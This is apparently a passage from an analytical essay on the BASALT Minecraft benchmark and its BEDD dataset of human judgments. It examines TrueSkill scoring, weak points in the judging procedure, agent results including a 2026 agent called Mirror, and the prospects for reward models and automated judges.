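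Judging by the published figures, KAIROS won in 2021 only because of the floor. Its average of 0.67 was due mainly to a score of 2.81 on MakeWaterfall. On BuildVillageHouse, where nobody made much progress, scores ranged only from −0.12 to 0.18. Without the floor, the differences between those scores would have been about eleven times as large, and those on FindCave and CreateVillageAnimalPen would also have grown. KAIROS would have come fourth, and the runner-up, obsidian, would have won. The floor was still a sensible choice, since Shah and colleagues report a typical TrueSkill standard deviation of 0.7 for a single submission, far more than the differences on BuildVillageHouse. In 2022 the ratings were so spread out, with humans at the top and the random agent at the bottom, that the floor seems to have had no effect.

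A normalised score depends on who else is in the pool. If three agents have TrueSkill means of 20, 25 and 30, their average is 25 and their standard deviation is 5, so the best one scores 1. If a human with a mean of 45 joins them, the average rises to 30 and the same agent scores 0, although its behaviour has not changed. Shah and colleagues therefore warn against comparing scores between years. For example, KAIROS scored 2.81 in 2021, higher than either human scored on the same task in 2022, but the 2021 table included no humans.

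The normalised score also leaves out uncertainty, because it uses only the mean of each rating. Xbox Live ranked players by the mean minus three standard deviations (μ − 3σ), so that nobody could reach the top on a few lucky wins. The BASALT retrospective plots the standard deviations for each task, but the final ranking does not use them. Shah and colleagues thought a second round of judging in 2021 could plausibly have changed the order of the top three teams.

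### Was TrueSkill a better choice than Elo?

Elo, the rating system used in chess, gives each player a single number and transfers points from the loser to the winner. In the BEDD paper, Milani and colleagues prefer TrueSkill to Elo because it can handle matches between more than two players and it estimates uncertainty.

The first advantage made no difference here, because every judgment in BEDD compares exactly two players. It would matter only if judges later ranked three or more videos at once, which Milani and colleagues suggest might be cheaper.

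The organisers used TrueSkill's second advantage, its uncertainty estimates, to decide which agents to compare next. Glicko, an extension of Elo described in *Empirical parameterization of the Elo Rating System* (2025), also adds a measure of uncertainty to each rating.

A better argument, which the BEDD paper does not make, is that TrueSkill explicitly models draws, which is useful because more than a third of the judgments were draws. There is also some evidence that TrueSkill is better at identifying close matches. Herbrich and colleagues tested TrueSkill and Elo on one-against-one games of Halo 2. Across all the games, TrueSkill predicted the winner wrongly 32.4 percent of the time and Elo 33.2 percent. They then took the games each system rated as most evenly matched and tested the other system's predictions on them. Elo was wrong on 40.6 percent of the games selected using TrueSkill,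 while TrueSkill was wrong on 30.8 percent of those selected using Elo. Close matches are the most informative for a rating system, so identifying them better could have saved the organisers some money.

### Weak points in the procedure

Choosing informative pairs makes the raw win rates misleading. A strong agent that mostly faces other strong agents may win only half its matches, and so may a weak agent that mostly faces weak ones. TrueSkill corrects for this by accounting for the opponent's rating. The choice of pairs also affects the draw rate, because evenly matched agents are more likely to draw.

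The TrueSkill standard deviations probably understate the uncertainty in the ratings. On average, each of the 17 players appeared in 80 to 108 judgments per task. The retrospective mentions ten test seeds, so if each player had one video per seed, each video was judged about eight to eleven times. TrueSkill treats each judgment as a separate performance. But if an agent happened to walk straight into a cave on one seed, ten judgments of that video are little evidence of how it would do in a new world.

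Milani and colleagues do not report how often two judges agreed on the same pair of videos, and the dataset may not contain enough repeat judgments to estimate agreement well. Seventeen players form 136 pairs, so each task has 1,360 possible pairs of videos over ten seeds, but no task has more than 914 judgments. Without a measure of agreement, it is hard to tell how much a close result depends on the agents and how much on who judged them. This matters most for questions of taste, such as which house looks better.

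The organisers did not collect demographic data about the judges, which protects their privacy but makes it impossible to check whether, for example, age or nationality affected their answers. All the instructions were in English. Milani and colleagues also acknowledge that "human-like" is vague, since beginners and experts play Minecraft very differently and the judges were not told which to have in mind.

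The MakeWaterfall form also contained an outdated line about taking the picture with a snowball. A judge waiting for a snowball could have concluded that nobody had taken a picture. The instructions were to choose Draw in that case, so the mistake may have added draws to the question about which picture was better. It affected all players in the same way and probably didn't change the ranking much, but researchers training a model on the picture question should check the written justifications for mentions of a missing snowball.

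## What do the judgments show, and can they be used to test new agents?

The 2022 judges rated both human players far above every agent on every task. The table gives the normalised scores from Milani and colleagues' retrospective for the humans, the top three teams, the two teams that worked with human preferences, the organisers' behavioural cloning baseline and the random agent.

| Player | Average | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | CreateVillageAnimalPen | BuildVillageHouse |
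|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.43 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 |
| Human 1 | 2.17 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| voggite | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Baseline | −0.32 | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | −0.38 | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 |
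| Random | −1.35 | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 |

GoUp's lead over the other teams came mostly from MakeWaterfall and BuildVillageHouse, where hand-written scripts carried out much of each task. On FindCave, which involves no building, UniTeam did better than GoUp by copying recorded play. GoUp came closest to the humans on MakeWaterfall. On CreateVillageAnimalPen it was more than 2 points behind them, a wider gap than between GoUp and an agent pressing keys at random.

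The two humans helped write the BEDD paper, so they presumably knew what the judges would look for. Their scores show what well-informed experts can do, and a typical Minecraft player might score lower.

Most of the other teams scored close together. Eight of the eleven teams in the full published table beat the baseline, the eighth by only 0.01. (The retrospective elsewhere counts eleven teams above the baselines, apparently the number of teams in the table. It also gives GoUp's total as 2.09, although the team's four scores add up to 2.91.) BEDD includes judgments of two teams that the table leaves out. Since normalised scores average zero across all 17 players, these two must have averaged about −0.8, between the baseline and the random agent.

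### What the detailed questions add

In the BEDD paper, Milani and colleagues break down the judges' answers for six players: the two humans, GoUp, UniTeam, the baseline and the random agent. No agent beat the humans on any question.

GoUp created waterfalls at close to the human rate, but it did much worse on everything else the judges considered, including the choice of location and the quality of the picture. On a test that only checked for a waterfall, GoUp would have looked almost human. On FindCave, GoUp often failed to find a cave, although the judges thought it was reasonably good at searching and at heading for likely areas. Milani and colleagues suspect that its cave detector limited its performance. If they are right, improving the detector would have helped more than improving navigation, which could not be inferred from the overall score of 0.31.

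Milani and colleagues also suggest using the random agent to check the judges' answers. This agent should do badly on every question except which player harmed the village least, because an agent that achieves nothing tends to do little damage. For the same reason, a good score for avoiding harm means little unless the agent also built something.

The breakdown uses 394 of the 3,049 judgments, or about 33 per player on each task. That is enough to make GoUp's large shortfalls believable, but small differences between agents could easily be due to chance.

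### The tone of the written reasons

Milani and colleagues also used TextBlob, a software package, to rate the judges' written reasons as positive, neutral or negative. About 92 percent of the reasons were positive when a human was one of the two players, compared with 74 percent for GoUp, 66 percent for UniTeam, 65 percent for the baseline and 63 percent for the random agent. Between 5 and 6 percent of the reasons were negative for the humans, compared with 28 percent for the random agent.

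These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main table appears to have swapped the neutral and negative columns, so it lists only 8 percent of the reasons for the random agent as negative. The appendix is more likely to be right. A similar breakdown by task in the main text agrees with the appendix on three tasks but has the same swap on FindCave.

The sentiment analysis reveals little about the agents, because each reason covers two players but gets only one label. One judge wrote that the left player had met all the requirements while the right player did nothing and behaved like a bot. TextBlob's label for that text counted equally for both players. This helps explain why most reasons were positive even for an agent acting at random. The reasons for UniTeam, the baseline and the random agent did not differ significantly in tone, although the agents' overall scores range from 0.13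 to −1.35.

The paper is also wrong about which judgments this analysis used. Milani and colleagues write that it covered the same 394 as the breakdown above, but their percentages and test results are consistent with 243 to 411 judgments per player. The baseline's 411 alone exceeds 394, so the figures must include matches against the other teams. A player's tone score therefore depends partly on which opponents it faced.

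Reading the judges' reasons is more useful than scoring their tone, because the reasons contain the sort of detail a developer needs. For example, one judge preferred a player who built a house but used the wrong type of block.

### Testing a new agent

Milani and colleagues set five rules for anyone who wants to report results on the benchmark:

1. The agent sees only the image on the screen.
2. Nobody modifies the Minecraft environments.
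3. Any simplification of the actions applies to every method in the comparison.
4. TrueSkill ranks the agents, using fixed test seeds.
5. Human judges make the final evaluation.

The BEDD paper lists 11 test seeds for each task, one more than the retrospective mentions. To test a new agent, a researcher records it in the world generated from each seed, loads the videos into the supplied web page and sends judges the link. The judges compare the new agent with players from 2022 who started in the same place.

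This is much cheaper than starting from scratch because the researcher pays only for matches that involve the new agent. In 2022, each player took part in about 360 judgments across the four tasks. At that year's rates, the same number for a new agent would take 32 hours of judging and cost about $1,750, compared with nearly $15,000 for the whole 2022 evaluation.

This procedure has some weaknesses. The paper lists the seeds that Milani and colleagues describe as held out from training, so anyone can train on those worlds. New judges may also have different standards from the judges of 2022, so it would be wise to have them repeat some of the old comparisons. And an agent much better than GoUp would win nearly all its matches against other agents, so only its matches against two humans would show how good it was.

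Milani and colleagues worry that, because all the data and code are public, researchers could overfit their methods to these four tasks and mistake the result for general progress. They recommend using or developing more tasks of this kind, in Minecraft and elsewhere.

### Mirror: a 2026 agent scored by different rules

Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, tested an agent called Mirror on all four tasks. Mirror uses a large video model to generate the next 1.6 seconds of play as a human player might continue it, based on recent play. A smaller model then infers which keys and mouse movements would produce those images. OpenAI's inverse dynamics model does the same job, but OpenAI trained it on recordings of human actions, while Mirror's learns by playing. Mirror's attempts to follow the generated video often fail, but it learns from each one what its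 own actions do. Random variation in the actions can produce moves it hasn't learned yet, such as breaking a block, while the video model keeps generating the same next step.

The team trained the video model on about 2,900 hours of OpenAI's contractor recordings and then on BEDD's demonstrations for each task. Neither model learned from the human players' actions, with the partial exception of the escape key. The team taught the video model to generate a grey screen at the point where the human quit, and a grey screen ends Mirror's episode. In 95 percent of BEDD's episodes, though, that point is just the end of the recording.

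After five hours of play in the game, Mirror achieved these success rates:

| Method | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | CreateVillageAnimalPen | BuildVillageHouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror, without action labels | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Mirror, with action labels | 91% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| VIPER, without action labels | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| UniTeam | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Behavioural cloning | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
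| KAIROS | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Four instruction-following Minecraft models | 36–45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GoUp (scripted building) | 36% | 36% | 18% | 91% |
| Humans | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

The version with action labels uses the same video model, but its smaller model learned from OpenAI's recordings of human actions instead of from its own play.

Each agent played 11 seeds, so one episode changes its success rate by about 9 percentage points. Mirror's 82 percent on FindCave is nine successes out of 11, which is compatible with a true rate from about 52 to 95 percent. UniTeam had seven successes, and a two-episode difference is weak evidence that Mirror is better. The evidence from MakeWaterfall is stronger, because Mirror succeeded four times and the eight other learned methods had no successes in 88 combined episodes.

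Ryu and colleagues believe that Mirror is the first agent to succeed at MakeWaterfall through learned behaviour alone. The 2021 runner-up, obsidian, may have done so earlier. Shah and colleagues report that obsidian's agent, trained purely by imitation, learned to stay near its waterfall and end the episode. Its task was easier because it had simplified controls and direct information about its inventory. Shah and colleagues give no success rate for it.

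The paper's abstract also claims that Mirror outperforms methods with hand-engineered knowledge of the tasks. But Mirror outperforms GoUp only on FindCave. The two tie on MakeWaterfall, and GoUp wins on the pen and house tasks. Averaged over the four tasks, GoUp succeeds 45 percent of the time and Mirror 30 percent.

No learned method built an acceptable pen or house. Task length may partly explain the failures on the house, since human players took six and a half minutes on average and Ryu and colleagues ran their video model for only about five minutes at a stretch. It does not explain the failures on the pen, which people finished in two minutes.

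### Yes-or-no scores against human judgments

Ryu and colleagues took the 2022 entries' episodes from BEDD's evaluation videos but replaced the judgments with their own yes-or-no criteria. On FindCave, an agent succeeds if it enters a cave or ravine, whether or not it then ends the episode. On MakeWaterfall, it has to place the water and finish with the waterfall in view. For Mirror, running out of time counts as taking the picture. They do not state their criteria for the pen or house tasks.

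These criteria are quick to apply and make the evaluation easy for others to repeat, but they leave out the questions of taste that BASALT's organisers wanted to include. For example, an ugly waterfall seen from a bad angle counts as much as a beautiful one.

On the house-building task, a yes-or-no score barely shows the large difference the judges saw between GoUp's houses and those built by people. Ryu and colleagues count GoUp's scripted houses as successful 91 percent of the time, close to the 100 percent for humans. The 2022 judges gave GoUp 1.11 on the same task and the humans 2.34 and 2.28. The other agents in the published table, apart from the random one, averaged about −0.3, so the judges placed GoUp roughly halfway between a typical agent and a human.

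Mirror plays from the screen with the full set of controls in unmodified worlds, as BEDD requires. But it has no TrueSkill ratings from human judges, so it can't be placed on the leaderboard. Its success rates can't be converted into TrueSkill ratings either. Mirror has already played the test seeds, so the team would only need to show its videos to judges to get ratings.

### Could the judgments train a reward model?

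The competition results so far give little reason to expect useful reward models from BEDD's judgments, but no team had those judgments to work with.

NotYourRL left its 2021 reward model out of its final entry because accurate predictions had not visibly improved the agent. This may be because the rules behind its preferences favoured human clips and later clips. A model could do well by recognising human-looking movement or guessing how far into the episode a clip came from, neither of which would show an agent how to build a pen. Shah and colleagues similarly suggest that the examples were easy to tell apart but contained too little information about the task.

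In 2022, KAIROS collected real human preferences during training and KABasalt planned to do the same. Both finished slightly below the behavioural cloning baseline. Neither result shows that preferences helped, but the differences are too small to show that they did harm, and KABasalt spent much of its effort getting the software to work.

BEDD's judgments come from people who watched whole episodes with the task description in front of them, so the judgments should be more informative than NotYourRL's rules. But the dataset is small for this purpose. Excluding draws, it has 1,914 judgments, an average of about 480 per task, covering fewer than 200 videos per task. A judgment of a twelve-minute episode also doesn't identify which minute decided the outcome, although the detailed answers and written reasons may help.

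With only 17 players, a model could also learn to recognise the players instead of good work. It might learn, for example, that a player with GoUp's scripted movements usually wins. Such a model would score well on new comparisons of the same players but could be useless for judging a new agent. To catch this, researchers should leave some players out of training entirely and test the model on them. Milani and colleagues do not recommend a particular data split.

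Even a model that passes this test might not improve an agent. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recommend checking both the reward model's accuracy and the behaviour of an agent trained with it. They describe BASALT as a good benchmark for methods based on human feedback, but BEDD is not one of the two human-preference datasets they list for control tasks.

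### Automated judges

Milani and colleagues also propose automated judges, which would watch two videos and predict which player a person would prefer. They would use these for quick feedback during development and keep human judges for the final evaluation. An automated judge can be useful even if it would make a poor reward model, because nobody has to train an agent against it.

Some evidence on how well this works comes from agents that browse the web. In *BrowserArena*, Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare two agents on the same task, then gave 25 of these comparisons to AI models and new human judges. Every judge could choose either agent or a tie. OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with the original person 68 percent of the time, and its o4-mini agreed 58 percent of the time. Anupam and colleagues see a sizable gap between AI and human preferences. But the majority vote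 of the new human judges matched the original choice only 63 percent of the time, so GPT-4o did no worse than people on this measure. Most of the human disagreement was about when to call a tie, and with ties excluded, the new majority always agreed with the original choice.

GPT-4o did best, with 79 percent agreement, when it had only a written log of each agent's steps. With only an animation of the screen, its agreement fell to 48 percent. The animation is closer to BEDD, whose agents leave no written account of what they were trying to do. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be much better at watching video.

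Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *State World Models*, used a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B-VL, to judge computer-generated clips by answering multiple-choice questions, such as which of several endings a clip shows. BEDD's factual questions, such as whether the pen has a gate, are similar and would be a sensible place to start. BEDD's videos are far longer, though. Zhang and colleagues sampled three frames per second from clips lasting a few seconds, or about 15 frames for a five-second clip. A twelve-minute house-building episode would need 2,160 frames at that rate, and the judge would have to watch two such episodes.

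BEDD could be used to test automated judges, since a model can be given the same pairs of videos and the same questions as the human judges. The model would have to do much better than always answering "draw", which would be right 37 percent of the time overall and 44 percent of the time on the two village tasks. It is harder to say how high a score to expect, because nobody has reported how often BEDD's human judges agree with each other. A model that matched them 70 percent of the time might be making many mistakes, or it might agree with them as often as another person would. Having new people judge 300 of the comparisons again would help settle this, and would cost about $1,500 at 2022 rates.
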